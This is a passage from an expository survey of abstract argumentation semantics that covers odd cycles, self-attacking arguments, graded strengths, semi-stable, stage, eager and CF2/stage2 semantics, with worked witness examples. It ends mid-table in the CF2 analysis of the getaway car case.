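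With three witnesses, preferred semantics accepts φ2 because it selects only maximal admissible sets. The empty set is also a complete extension, and grounded semantics selects it, so admissibility alone doesn't determine the verdict on φ2. Still, no semantics that requires admissibility can accept any argument in a plain odd cycle. CF2, the solution Baroni and Giacomin favor, does not require admissibility and justifies neither φ1 nor φ2, however many witnesses there are.

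Bench-Capon (2016) defends the traditional verdict in *Dilemmas and paradoxes*. He sees an even cycle as a dilemma, in which we can choose either side, and an odd cycle as a paradox, in which any choice refutes itself. If John and Mary each say that what the other says is false, we can believe one of them. With three people in the cycle, believing any one of them gives us a reason to disbelieve that person.

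Bench-Capon applies this to a case with the same structure as the red and blue cars. John, one of five people in a cycle of accusations, says he was born in Colchester. Lesley, who is not in the cycle, says he wasn't. Bench-Capon thinks we should accept Lesley's word, because no position we can consistently hold makes John credible. With four people in the cycle, one of the two positions would have made John credible, and his claim would have seriously challenged Lesley's. So whether anyone can credibly challenge Lesley does depend on whether the cycle has an odd or even number of people, even though she isn't one of them.

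This is persuasive for Bench-Capon's examples, but it doesn't apply as easily to Pollock's. Each of Bench-Capon's speakers says that another's statement is *false*, and with an odd number of speakers, there is no consistent way to decide who is telling the truth. Baroni and Giacomin's witnesses question one another's *reliability*, which creates no paradox. Ann could be reliable while Bob and Carol are both unreliable. Bob's accusation against Carol would then be correct, even though his word alone gives us no reason to believe it. Since Ann may well be reliable, the car may well be red, and accepting φ2 outright looks too confident.

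Both stories produce the same graph, so a semantics that uses only the graph has to treat them alike. If the dispute depends on what the witnesses said, no such semantics can give the right answer in both cases. Bench-Capon similarly urges people to check how they have represented the arguments before adopting a new semantics. He also acknowledges that his intuitions come from law, where a court must find for one side, and that people in other fields may reasonably have different ones.

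### Finding the cycles responsible

If a framework has no stable extension, breaking every odd cycle would produce one, but it would often change more than necessary. Schulz's *On Stable Labellings and Odd-Length Cycles in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* gives an example with two three-cycles, one through a, b and c and the other through d, e and f, where b also attacks d. All six arguments are undecided. No change that leaves the first cycle untouched can produce a stable extension, but deleting the attack from b to c settles both cycles. We then accept b, c and e and reject a, d and f.

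Schulz locates such cycles by looking for a group of undecided arguments that can all reach one another by following attacks, and that no undecided argument outside the group attacks. We can find one by starting from any undecided argument and repeatedly following attacks backwards through undecided arguments. Repairing one group can expose another. If we delete the attack from c to a instead, we accept a and reject b, so no accepted argument attacks the second cycle and it stays undecided. The number of repairs needed ranges from one in total, in Schulz's best case, to one for every odd cycle, in her worst case.

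*On the Responsibility for Undecisiveness in Preferred and Stable Labellings* (Schulz and Toni, 2019) applies the idea to a physician choosing between therapies. In one study, therapy A was more effective than B. In another, B was more effective than both C and D, and in a third, C was more effective than A. The study that recommends D is incoherent and contains evidence against its own conclusion, so its argument attacks itself. The arguments for A, B, C and D are all undecided, so the physician has no therapy to prescribe.

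Fixing D's self-attack would not produce a stable extension. Schulz and Toni show that no way of labelling A, B and C in or out satisfies the conditions for all three labels, so any repair must change something about at least one of them. New evidence against A would be enough, because the physician could then accept B and reject C and D. New evidence against B would make C acceptable but leave D undecided, since B is the only other argument that attacks D. The physician would then have a therapy to prescribe, but there would still be no stable extension.

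## Arguments that attack themselves

Suppose Ann says the getaway car was red. Bob then says that he and Ann had both been drinking that night, so neither of them is a reliable witness. If that is a reason to distrust Ann, it is equally a reason to distrust what Bob just said. An argument like Bob's, which gives a reason to reject itself, is called *self-attacking*.

A self-attacking argument can have a true conclusion, since Bob may really have been drunk. But the argument conflicts with itself, so no conflict-free set contains it, whatever else we add to the graph or remove from it. This makes it different from a weak argument, which we can accept if nothing opposes it, and from a refuted argument, which we can accept if someone refutes the arguments against it.

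We may still accept a self-attacking argument's conclusion if another argument supports it. Baroni and colleagues give an example from logic programming, where the rule "p if c, d and not p" produces a self-attacking argument because it derives p from the assumption that p does not hold. Another rule in the program leads to p without that assumption. In the program's only stable extension, we reject the first argument and accept the second, so we accept p.

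### Where self-attacks come from

Contradictory premises are one source of self-attack. In the logical model of *A Plausibility Semantics for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014), an argument attacks itself exactly when its premises are inconsistent. Such an argument can threaten unrelated claims. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, imagines two equally reliable friends, one of whom says it is raining while the other says it isn't. If it is raining, then either it is raining or the museum is closed. Combined with the claim that it isn't raining, this implies that the museum is closed. We could derive any other claim in the same way, so if such arguments kept their force, they would cast doubt on every defeasible conclusion.

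Pollock calls an argument self-defeating if some of its steps defeat others. This is slightly broader than self-attack, because the final conclusion doesn't have to attack any of the steps. The conclusion about the museum, for instance, doesn't contradict either friend.

A conclusion can also undercut a step that led to it. Pollock's best-known example comes from *Self-Defeating Arguments* (1991). We know that people generally tell the truth, that Robert says the elephant beside him looks pink, and that Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. We could then reason as follows:

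1. Robert says the elephant looks pink, so it looks pink.
2. It looks pink, so it is pink.
3. Robert is beside a pink elephant, so he is unreliable.

The third step undercuts the first, which relied on Robert's word. Like Bob's statement, Robert's testimony casts doubt on its own source, but it takes some reasoning to see this.

Researchers sometimes add self-attacking arguments to a framework on purpose. *Inconsistent Databases and Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks* (2026) translates repairing an inconsistent database into a question about extensions. If one entry depends on others, auxiliary arguments attack it, so it can belong to a repair only if other entries defend it. The auxiliary arguments also attack themselves, which keeps them out of every extension.

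### How a self-attack blocks another argument

Let s be Bob's argument, and let b be Ann's argument that the car was red. Then s attacks both itself and b, and b attacks nothing. Dung ended his 1995 paper with this graph and remarked that one can argue for accepting b because s defeats itself.

The only conflict-free sets are ∅ and {b}. The set {b} is not admissible, because b doesn't attack s. That leaves ∅ as the only admissible set, so the grounded, preferred, semi-stable and ideal extensions are all empty. There is no stable extension, since neither ∅ nor {b} attacks s.

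Stage semantics selects the conflict-free sets with the largest range and does not require them to defend themselves. The range of {b} is {b}, while the range of ∅ is empty, so {b} is the only stage extension. CF2 and stage2 go through the graph one strongly connected component at a time. A component is a maximal group of arguments that can all reach one another by following attacks. Here s and b are in separate components. Both semantics reject s, so b has no accepted attacker and they accept it. As Baroni and Giacomin put it, in CF2 an argument outside the extension cannot defeat any other argument.

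Labels show why the other semantics leave both arguments undecided. If s were in, all its attackers would have to be out, but s attacks itself. If s were out, it would need an attacker that is in, and its only attacker is s. So s is undecided, and b is undecided too, because its only attacker, s, is neither in nor out.

Pollock similarly distinguishes arguments that are defeated outright, which can't affect other arguments, from those that are only provisionally defeated, which are still "infectious". Ann would therefore be better off if someone else had discredited Bob. If we add an unattacked argument t that attacks s, all the semantics just mentioned accept t and b. Without an argument like t, a debater who can't refute a claim might still block it with an objection that refutes itself.

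### Does an incoherent objection need an answer?

The case for accepting b has three premises:

1. We have to answer an objection only if someone could consistently hold it.
2. Nobody can consistently hold s.
3. Nothing except s attacks b.

The second and third premises are true of the graph, so only the first is in dispute. Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, accepts it on the grounds that attacks from self-attacking arguments are irrational. Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht, in *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*, compare s to a zombie and ask why b should have to counterattack s when s already attacks itself.

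Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, appeal to fairness between debaters. Admissibility requires the person defending a claim to give one consistent account, while the opponent may raise objections that contradict one another. They call this asymmetry "Master versus Ignoramus". In their debate games, an opponent may advance only conflict-free sets of arguments, so the opponent cannot use s.

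But people often raise objections that they don't hold themselves. A good way to criticise a position is to adopt its premises and show that they lead to problems. The elephant example can be read this way. Let b now be the argument that the elephant looks pink, and let s be the whole chain of reasoning up to Robert's unreliability. Since s undercuts the first step, it attacks both b and itself. Nothing in b attacks s, so the graph is the same as before.

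If we ignore s, we accept both that the elephant looks pink and that it is pink, because only s attacks the arguments for those claims. Pollock considers a rule with this effect, which treats self-defeating arguments as defeated outright, and finds the result "most peculiar". If the elephant is pink and Robert is unreliable near pink elephants, it follows deductively that he is unreliable here, so we can't accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Pollock thinks it would be unreasonable to accept even that the elephant looks pink.

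A defender of the first premise can reply that the graph is missing an attack. Pollock proposed one in 1991, which he called *indirect defeat*. It lets the argument that Robert is unreliable near pink elephants defeat the argument that the elephant looks pink, so b has a coherent attacker and ignoring s does no harm. By 1994 Pollock had decided that his earlier attempts to deal with such cases had failed. His new theory leaves steps without a status when none can be assigned consistently, so it justifies none of the conclusions drawn from Robert's statement.

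Another of Pollock's examples shows that s can rely on b without giving us reason to doubt b, despite what the elephant example might suggest. A newspaper describes a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, so for each one we have a reason to conclude that it will. But if every ticket loses, the lottery isn't as described, so the report is wrong. This argument relies on the report it attacks, so it also attacks itself, but we should still believe the newspaper.

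The mistake here is combining the million predictions. One ticket must win, so any 999,999 of the predictions together are evidence against the remaining one. Pollock's 1994 theory takes these conflicts into account, so it rejects the argument against the newspaper and accepts the report.

Whether we should doubt b therefore depends on which step of s is wrong, and the arrows between s and b don't show that. Bob's objection is harder to judge. If his statement is the only evidence that anyone had been drinking, discrediting him leaves no evidence against Ann. Yet most people would still trust Ann less after hearing him, perhaps because a drunk witness can still be right about who was drinking.

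### Deleting self-attackers

The simplest remedy is to delete every self-attacking argument and then apply any semantics. *SCF2* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2019) defines this deletion as an operation that can modify any semantics. In the graph of s and b, it leaves only b, which every semantics then accepts, including stable semantics. In the earlier case, where Ann's and Bob's arguments attack each other and Bob's also attacks itself, ideal semantics already accepted Ann's argument. After deletion, grounded semantics accepts it too.

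This remedy resolves every case in favour of the same side of the dispute. Under it, we must accept that Robert's elephant is pink. In the database translation, it would remove the auxiliary arguments, so entries would no longer need the defence that their dependencies require.

Deleting self-attacking arguments also does nothing about longer odd cycles. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks both x and b. No argument attacks itself, so there is nothing to delete.

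| Semantics | s attacks itself and b | The same graph without s | Three-cycle with an attack on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, preferred, semi-stable, ideal | ∅ | {b} | ∅ |
| Stable | no extension | {b} | no extension |
| Stage, CF2, stage2 | {b} | {b} | {x, b}, {y, b}, {z} |

The last row shows that cycle length matters even for stage, CF2 and stage2. They justify b when its attacker is the self-attacking argument s, but not when its attacker is z, which belongs to a three-cycle. These semantics can accept z and reject b because {z} is conflict-free, but they can't accept s because {s} isn't.

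Baumann and colleagues think b should be acceptable in both cases, since z also defeats itself indirectly, by attacking its only possible defender. But deleting the whole three-cycle would be a mistake, because an outside argument can break it, as Dora's did. If an unattacked argument attacks y, for example, we accept z and reject b. No outside argument can make s acceptable. Baumann and colleagues instead weaken admissibility so that a set can ignore attackers that have no chance of acceptance. They prove that deleting self-attackers never changes which sets are admissible in this weaker sense.

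### Self-attacks in graded semantics

Graded semantics give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. One of the most studied, the *h-categorizer*, sets an argument's strength to 1/(1 + t), where t is the total strength of its attackers, so an argument with no attackers has strength 1.

The only attacker of s is s, so its strength v must satisfy v = 1/(1 + v). The positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The only attacker of b is also s, so b has the same strength. The h-categorizer therefore ranks Ann's testimony no higher than Bob's, even though only Bob's discredits itself.

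*On Restricting the Impact of Self-Attacking Arguments in Gradual Semantics* (Beuselinck, Delobelle and Vesic) shows that this result reflects a conflict between two attractive principles. *Equivalence* requires two arguments to have the same strength if their attackers are equally strong. *Self-Contradiction* requires every self-attacking argument to be weaker than every argument that doesn't attack itself. Since s and b have the same attacker, Equivalence requires them to be equally strong, but Self-Contradiction requires b to be stronger, so no graded semantics can satisfy both.

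Beuselinck and colleagues choose Self-Contradiction. Their semantics, *nsa* ("no self-attacks"), gives every self-attacking argument strength 0 and uses the h-categorizer's formula for the others. They prove that deleting the self-attackers and then applying the h-categorizer gives the remaining arguments the same strengths. In our example, s gets 0 and b gets 1.

An older semantics by Matt and Toni also gives self-attackers strength 0, but still lets them weaken other arguments. It calculates an argument's strength from a game in which a proponent chooses a set containing that argument and an opponent chooses any set. The proponent scores nothing if her own set contains a conflict. Otherwise, she scores more for attacking the opponent's set and less for each attack on her own. The opponent's set may contain conflicts, so he can play s against b, which limits b's strength to 0.25.

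We can see how much force each semantics gives the self-attacker by replacing s with an ordinary argument that has no attackers:

| Semantics | Strength of s | Strength of b | Strength of b against an ordinary attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-categorizer | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.5 |
| Matt and Toni | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| nsa | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In Matt and Toni's semantics, s loses all its strength by attacking itself, but this doesn't weaken its attack on b. Under the h-categorizer, s still weakens b, but less than an ordinary attacker would.

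Matt and Toni's semantics is also impractical. Beuselinck and colleagues tested all three semantics on 2,160 random graphs with up to 500 arguments. Matt and Toni's always reached the 900-second time limit on graphs with more than 15 arguments, while the other two took less than a second on average.

The nsa semantics has to give up other principles besides Equivalence. According to one of them, an argument should fall below full strength only if it has an attacker with strength above 0. But nsa gives s a strength of 0 even though its only attacker is s itself, which has strength 0. In effect, nsa treats a self-attack as a defect in the argument rather than as an ordinary attack.

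As with deletion, this special treatment doesn't extend to longer cycles. In a plain cycle of two or more arguments, both nsa and the h-categorizer give every argument a strength of 0.618, whether the cycle's length is odd or even. If one of those arguments also attacks b, then b also gets 0.618.

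## Semi-stable and stage semantics: leaving as little undecided as possible

Stable semantics gives no extensions when no conflict-free set has a range that covers the whole framework. Semi-stable and stage semantics instead select sets whose range is as large as possible, even if it leaves out some arguments.

### Two ways to maximise range

One range is larger than another if it contains every argument in the other and at least one other argument. A complete extension is a *semi-stable extension* if no other complete extension has a larger range. A conflict-free set is a *stage extension* if no other conflict-free set has a larger range. A stage extension therefore doesn't have to defend its members.

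In the Tweety example, a attacks b and b attacks c. If we add an unrelated argument s that attacks itself, there is no longer a stable extension, so we can't use stable semantics to conclude anything about Tweety. The largest range of any conflict-free set is now {a, b, c}, and only {a, c} has it. This set is also complete, so semi-stable and stage semantics both return {a, c} and leave only s undecided.

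The range of a complete extension is the set of arguments that are in or out. A semi-stable extension is a complete extension with maximal range, so it leaves as little as possible undecided. A preferred extension instead accepts as much as possible.

"As little as possible" is judged by which arguments remain undecided, not by how many. If one complete extension leaves only x undecided and another leaves only y and z undecided, neither range contains the other, so both extensions can be semi-stable.

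### Where the two semantics come from

Verheij defined both kinds of extension in *Two Approaches to Dialectical Argumentation* (1996). He was interested in how a dispute develops as people raise new arguments. A *stage* records which arguments people have taken into account so far and which of those are defeated. In the Tweety example, someone who considers c, then b, then a first accepts c, then rejects it, then accepts it again.

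At any stage, an accepted argument needs a defence only against the attackers already taken into account. A stage extension takes as many arguments into account as possible, and those arguments form its range. Verheij also defined *admissible-stage extensions*, which must defend their members against every attacker in the framework. These are the semi-stable extensions.

Ten years later, Caminada independently rediscovered the second kind in *Semi-Stable Semantics* and gave it its present name. He wanted to replace stable semantics in fields that still used it, such as logic programming. He acknowledged Verheij's earlier work, which he thought had received too little attention because it appeared at a small local conference and few people had adopted the idea of stages. The two later wrote a paper together and used Caminada's name.

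### Why they agree with stable semantics

Suppose a framework has a stable extension S. The range of S is the whole framework, so no set can have a larger one. S is also conflict-free and complete, which makes it both a stage extension and a semi-stable extension. Any other stage or semi-stable extension must also have the whole framework as its range, because otherwise S would have a larger one. Any conflict-free set with that range is stable. So whenever stable extensions exist, both semantics return exactly those extensions.

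*Semi-Stable Semantics* (Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne), the longer journal version of Caminada's paper, calls this property *backward compatibility*. It lets us test for stable extensions by finding one semi-stable extension and checking whether it leaves any argument undecided. If it does, the framework has no stable extension. Otherwise, all the semi-stable extensions are stable.

They also ask for *non-interference*: two frameworks with no attacks between them shouldn't affect each other's results. If a medical system reasons about two unrelated patients, a problem in one patient's file shouldn't change the other's diagnosis. Semi-stable and stage semantics both satisfy non-interference, but stable semantics doesn't, as the example with Tweety and s shows.

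Every semi-stable extension is also preferred. If a complete extension E is part of a larger complete extension E′, then E′ attacks everything that E attacks and has a member that E neither contains nor attacks. E′ therefore has a larger range, so E isn't semi-stable. Semi-stable semantics thus keeps only the preferred extensions that leave no more undecided than necessary.

A finite framework always has at least one semi-stable and one stage extension, because it has only finitely many sets to compare. Caminada and Verheij, in *On the Existence of Semi-Stable Extensions*, give an infinite framework with no semi-stable extension. It has three endless series of arguments:

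- Each A attacks itself.
- Each B attacks all earlier Bs, the A with the same number, and all earlier As.
- Each B and the C with the same number attack each other.

An admissible set can contain at most one B. Choosing a later B always rejects more of the As, so for every admissible set there is another with a larger range. Preferred extensions still exist, as they do in every framework.

### Ignoring the least that blocks a stable answer

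Another way to describe stage semantics is that we find a largest part of the framework that has a stable extension, ignore all other arguments and their attacks, and return the stable extensions of that part. Baroni and colleagues state that this gives exactly the stage extensions.

Any conflict-free set is a stable extension of its own range, because it attacks everything in that range that it doesn't contain. Conversely, if a part of the framework has a stable extension, that part lies within the extension's range. So the largest parts with a stable extension are the largest ranges of conflict-free sets.

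Caminada and colleagues compare this with two ways of handling contradictory beliefs. Stage semantics resembles discarding just enough beliefs to remove the contradiction and then reasoning normally, perhaps trying every minimal way of doing so. Semi-stable semantics resembles keeping all the beliefs and adopting a more tolerant logic.

The difference matters whenever an undecided argument attacks another argument. Under semi-stable semantics, the undecided argument can still prevent us from accepting its target, whereas under stage semantics we ignore it. So when the only argument against Ann's testimony about the red car is Bob's self-attacking one, we accept her testimony under stage semantics but leave both arguments undecided under semi-stable semantics.

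### The three-cycle

In the three-cycle of Ann, Bob and Carol, where a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, the empty set is the only complete extension, so it is also the only semi-stable extension. Semi-stable semantics therefore returns an extension where stable semantics returns none, but that extension contains none of the three arguments.

Stage semantics compares four conflict-free sets:

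| Set | Range | What we ignore |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | everything |
| {a} | {a, b} | c |
| {b} | {b, c} | a |
| {c} | {a, c} | b |

Each of the last three sets is a stage extension. If we ignore Carol's statement, for example, nothing opposes Ann's, which defeats Bob's. The three extensions have no member in common, so stage semantics doesn't justify any of the statements either, but it does add that each witness could be right.

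This affects the arguments that depend on the witnesses. In the getaway car example, where only the argument for a red car relies on Ann's word, semi-stable semantics, like preferred semantics, justifies the blue car when there are three witnesses. Stage semantics justifies neither colour, because the extensions that accept Ann or Bob allow either one. It also justifies neither when there are four witnesses.

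But stage semantics can't always treat odd and even cycles alike. When an outside argument φ and the argument of Ann's accuser attack each other, stable semantics justifies φ with three witnesses but not with four. Any backward-compatible semantics has to reproduce this difference.

*Paracoherent Answer Set Semantics meets Argumentation Frameworks* (Amendola and Ricca, 2019) gives an example in which neither semantics helps much. Mark, John, Annie and Shrek need to share rooms. Mark would most like to share with John, John with Annie, and Annie with Mark. All three would rather share with each other than with Shrek, who wants to be alone.

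The arguments are the possible pairs. A pair attacks another if someone who belongs to both prefers the first. The three pairs without Shrek form a three-cycle, and the only admissible set is the empty one, so semi-stable semantics accepts no pairs. Stage semantics accepts a pair of friends and also the pair of the third friend with Shrek, because adding the pair with Shrek enlarges the range. Amendola and Ricca think a sensible compromise would pair two friends and leave Shrek alone.

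They propose a third generalisation of stable semantics that gives this result. It favours sets that could be made stable by adding attacks from as few arguments as possible. It too agrees with stable semantics whenever a stable extension exists.

### A tie broken by an unrelated dispute

Suppose a barman says that Carol was sober when she spoke to the police (a), and a waitress says that she was drunk (b). These arguments contradict each other, so each attacks the other. Carol had told the police that Dan is unreliable (c). If she was drunk, we have a reason to disregard her statement, so b also attacks c. Dan says that Eve is unreliable (d), and Eve says that Carol is unreliable (e), so c, d and e form a three-cycle.

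This graph appeared earlier as an example of how stable semantics can break a tie. Its two preferred extensions are {a}, whose range is {a, b}, and {b, d}, whose range is the whole framework. Only {b, d} is stable, and it is therefore the only semi-stable and stage extension. Under both semantics, the conclusion is that Carol was drunk.

As with stable semantics, the objection is that the quarrel gives us no evidence about whether Carol had been drinking. Without the quarrel, the barman and the waitress would still be equally credible.

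Dvořák and Gaggl's *Stage Semantics and the SCC-recursive Schema for Argumentation Semantics* compares semantics using a requirement called *directionality*, which makes the objection precise. If nothing outside a group of arguments attacks the group, then arguments outside it shouldn't affect the verdict on its members. Nothing outside {a, b} attacks a or b. Taken alone, this pair has the extensions {a} and {b}, but in the full graph only b of the two is accepted. Stable, semi-stable and stage semantics therefore all violate directionality.

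Semi-stable semantics could not avoid this without giving up backward compatibility. Any semantics that agrees with stable semantics whenever stable extensions exist must return {a} and {b} for the pair but only {b, d} for the full graph, which violates directionality. Non-interference doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the pair is unconnected to the other arguments, and here b attacks c.

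Verheij, who discussed this graph ten years before Caminada, defended the result by arguing that an extension with a larger range is "better informed" because it takes more arguments into account. This doesn't seem right for the barman and the waitress. Someone who believes the barman may have listened carefully to Carol, Dan and Eve and found no reason to prefer any of them. Being undecided about their statements doesn't make that person less informed.

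Caminada and colleagues have a better defence, that stable semantics already gives {b, d}. They want to change stable semantics only where it fails. This makes sense when a framework represents a puzzle or a scheduling problem, because programmers want each stable extension to be a complete solution. If no complete solution contains a, it is correct to exclude a, however far the obstacle is from a.

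So the right verdict depends on what the graph represents. A partial solution to a puzzle is useless if we can't complete it, but a belief about Carol's drinking may be reasonable even if it leaves other questions open.

The preference for b is also easy to undo. Suppose we add a self-attacking argument f, which the barman's argument a also attacks. Believing the barman now leaves c, d and e undecided, and believing the waitress leaves f undecided. Neither range contains the other, so {a} and {b, d} are both semi-stable and we are back to a tie. Yet f is no more evidence about Carol than the quarrel was. A debater who knew that the judge was maximising range could add such arguments on purpose.

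### Rejecting an argument that nobody attacks

Stage semantics has a further problem that semi-stable semantics avoids. Suppose Bob says that he and Ann were both too drunk to be reliable witnesses. This argument, c, attacks itself. It is also attacked by b, a doctor's statement that Bob was concussed and remembers nothing about that night. Argument a attacks b by citing the clinic's records, which show that the doctor never examined Bob. Nothing attacks a.

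It seems clear that we should accept the records and reject the doctor's claim. The only complete extension is {a}, so it is also the only semi-stable extension.

The range of {a} is {a, b}, and the range of {b} is {b, c}. Neither range contains the other, so {a} and {b} are both stage extensions. Stage semantics therefore lets us believe the doctor and ignore the records that refute her. It also doesn't justify a, so a cautious reasoner who uses it accepts less than the grounded extension contains.

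The description in terms of ignored arguments explains how this happens. The full framework has no stable extension, because we can't accept a together with any argument that attacks c. Ignoring c solves the problem, but so does ignoring a, because b can then defeat c. Each solution ignores only one argument, and stage semantics has no rule for ignoring the one that causes the problem.

Baroni and colleagues call this behaviour "rather hard to justify", and Caminada and colleagues see no good reason to exclude a. Dvořák and Gaggl show that the stage extensions are still {a} and {b} if an attack from c to b is added.

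The problem can arise without self-attacks, so deleting self-attacking arguments would fix this graph but not the problem in general. We can replace c with a three-cycle in which c attacks d, d attacks e and e attacks c. As before, a attacks b and b attacks c. The stage extensions are now {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e} and {b, d}. Each covers all but one of the five arguments, and {b, d} leaves out a. Dvořák and Gaggl's repair, *stage2*, applies stage semantics to one strongly connected component at a time, so we accept a and reject b before turning to the cycle.

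### Accepting conclusions that contradict each other

Conflict-free sets can also cause trouble when we look at what the arguments conclude. Caminada and colleagues show this with a small logical example, which we can turn into a case about a theft. One witness says that Max was the thief, and another says that it was Leo. We know that there was only one thief. This gives us five arguments:

- m: Max did it, because the first witness says so.
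- l: Leo did it, because the second witness says so.
- m′: Max did it and there was only one thief, so Leo didn't do it.
- l′: Leo did it and there was only one thief, so Max didn't do it.
- o: There was only one thief.

In their formalism, an argument attacks another if it concludes the opposite of a defeasible step in the other. So m′ attacks l and l′, and l′ attacks m and m′. But m and l don't attack each other, because "Max did it" isn't the negation of "Leo did it". The set {m, l, o} is therefore conflict-free, even though its conclusions can't all be true.

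Stage semantics rejects this set at first, because its range contains only its own three members, while {m, m′, o} covers all five arguments. Now suppose we add two self-attacking arguments, f and g, where m attacks f and l attacks g. The range of {m, l, o} now includes both f and g, while the range of {m, m′, o} lacks g and that of {l, l′, o} lacks f. None of these three ranges contains another, so all three sets are stage extensions, including {m, l, o}, which accepts both that Max was the only thief and that Leo was.

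Admissibility rules this out. To accept m, we have to defend it against l′, so we need an accepted argument that attacks l′. We can dispute only the step in l′ from the second witness's word to Leo's guilt. But l relies on the same step, so any argument that attacks l′ there also attacks l, and we can't accept that argument together with l.

Caminada and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works more generally. If the undisputed information is consistent and the formalism allows every logically valid inference, an admissible set never has contradictory conclusions, and neither does a semi-stable extension, since it is admissible. This guarantee seems a stronger reason to prefer semi-stable semantics than its treatment of any one graph, at least when the arguments come from a logical system of this kind. Verheij's own system doesn't use classical consistency, so the problem doesn't arise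 there.

### Eager semantics

Semi-stable semantics can return several extensions. To obtain a single answer, Caminada introduced *eager semantics* in *Comparing Two Unique Extension Semantics for Formal Argumentation*. The *eager extension* is the largest admissible set that every semi-stable extension contains. A finite framework always has exactly one. The ideal extension is defined the same way, but with preferred extensions instead of semi-stable ones. Since every semi-stable extension is preferred, the eager extension contains the ideal extension and sometimes more.

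The table compares the results for the graphs discussed in this section.

| Framework | Preferred | Semi-stable | Stage | Ideal | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-cycle | ∅ | ∅ | {a}, {b}, {c} | ∅ | ∅ |
| Barman and waitress | {a}, {b, d} | {b, d} | {b, d} | ∅ | {b, d} |
| The same, where a also attacks self-attacking f | {a}, {b, d} | {a}, {b, d} | {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, e}, {b, d} | ∅ | ∅ |
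| Records, doctor and Bob | {a} | {a} | {a}, {b} | {a} | {a} |

In the second row, the ideal extension contains neither the barman nor the waitress, while the eager extension contains the waitress. Anyone who objects to how semi-stable semantics breaks this tie has the same reason to object to eager semantics, which gives that result as its only answer.

### The cost of comparing ranges

We can check whether a set is a stable extension by confirming that it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. Checking a semi-stable extension takes more work, because we also have to rule out every admissible set with a larger range. Caminada and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete. Finding one admissible set with a larger range is enough to show that a set is not semi-stable, but no known method can always confirm quickly that a set is semi-stable.

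The extra comparison also makes it harder to find the status of a single argument. Amendola and Ricca list the known results for stable, semi-stable and stage semantics:

| Question | Stable | Semi-stable | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument belong to some extension? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Does it belong to every extension? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |

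Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete and Π₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete and coNP-complete ones. For stable semantics, the first question is whether some set contains the argument and passes a quick test. For semi-stable and stage semantics, the set must also be one that no other set beats, so checking each candidate requires a further search.

Preferred semantics falls in between. For it, the first question is only NP-complete, while the second is Π₂ᴾ-complete, as it is for semi-stable semantics.

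We can settle the status of some arguments without the full search. Caminada proves that every semi-stable extension contains the grounded extension, which is easy to compute, and that an argument in no admissible set belongs to no semi-stable extension. If an argument belongs to an admissible set and no admissible set attacks it, then at least one semi-stable extension contains it. This last result applies to Dan's statement in the barman and waitress example. We can defend his statement by believing the waitress, and its only attacker is Carol's statement, which belongs to no admissible set.

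## CF2 and stage2: deciding one connected group of arguments at a time

Semi-stable and stage semantics compare ranges across the whole framework, so a dispute among Carol, Dan and Eve could decide whether Carol had been drinking. Under CF2 and stage2, we instead follow the direction of the attacks, settle one connected group of arguments at a time, and never revise an earlier choice because of a later one.

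Baroni and Giacomin introduced CF2 in 2003, mainly because preferred semantics treats three witnesses differently from four. In *SCC-recursiveness* (2005), Baroni, Giacomin and Guida then showed that the same procedure can produce Dung's semantics. Dvořák and Gaggl later changed one step of CF2 to obtain stage2.

### Components and the order between them

Two arguments belong to the same strongly connected component if we can get from each to the other by following attacks. An argument on no cycle is a component by itself. In the barman and waitress example, the barman's argument a and the waitress's argument b attack each other, so {a, b} is one component. The arguments of Carol, Dan and Eve form a three-cycle, so {c, d, e} is another. The two components are separate because the waitress's argument attacks Carol's, but no path of attacks leads from {c, d, e} back to {a, b}.

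If we shrink each component to a single point, the resulting graph has no cycles. A cycle would mean there was a path from one component X to another component Y and a path back. Since arguments in the same component can all reach one another, every argument in X could then reach every argument in Y and vice versa, so X and Y would be a single component. A finite framework therefore always has at least one component that no other component attacks, and we can start there.

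### The procedure

1. Divide the framework into components.
2. In each component that no other component attacks, choose a set of arguments by a fixed rule.
3. Set the chosen arguments aside as accepted. Delete the rest of those components, along with every later argument that a chosen argument attacks.
4. Divide what remains into components again and go back to step 2, until nothing remains.

The accepted arguments form one extension. To find the others, we repeat the procedure with every choice that the rule allows in step 2.

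*CF2* allows any maximal conflict-free set, meaning one that would contain a conflict if we added any other argument from the component. *Stage2* allows only conflict-free sets whose range within the component is as large as possible.

In the barman and waitress example, both rules first let us choose a or b. If we choose a, we delete b and the three-cycle stays intact. We can then accept any one of its members, which gives {a, c}, {a, d} and {a, e}. If we choose b, we delete a and c, because b attacks both. This breaks the three-cycle, so d and e are each their own component. Nothing attacks d, so we accept it and delete e, which gives {b, d}. Because we can choose either a or b, the barman and the waitress are equally credible again, as they should be.

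A later component cannot affect an earlier choice, so directionality should hold. Dvořák and Gaggl report that it does for any semantics of this kind that returns at least one extension for every framework.

*The cf2 argumentation semantics revisited* (Gaggl and Woltran, 2013) gives a larger example, where one choice can break up a whole component. A three-cycle of a, b and c comes first, and b attacks both d and e. The argument d is a component by itself and attacks f. In the last component, e and f attack each other, and f, g, h and i form a four-cycle. If we choose a or c, we can accept d, which deletes f. No cycles are left, so we accept e, g and i and reject h. If we choose b, we delete d and e but the four-cycle remains, and we complete the extension with either f and h, or g and i.

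### The getaway car with three witnesses

In the getaway car case, Ann's, Bob's and Carol's arguments (a, b and c) form a three-cycle. Two other arguments, φ1 (the car was red) and φ2 (the car was blue), attack each other, and c also attacks φ1. Preferred semantics justifies φ2.

The components are {a, b, c} and {φ1, φ2}, and the first attacks the second. The maximal conflict-free sets in the first component are {a}, {b} and {c}.

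| Choice | What happens to φ1 | CF2 extensions |
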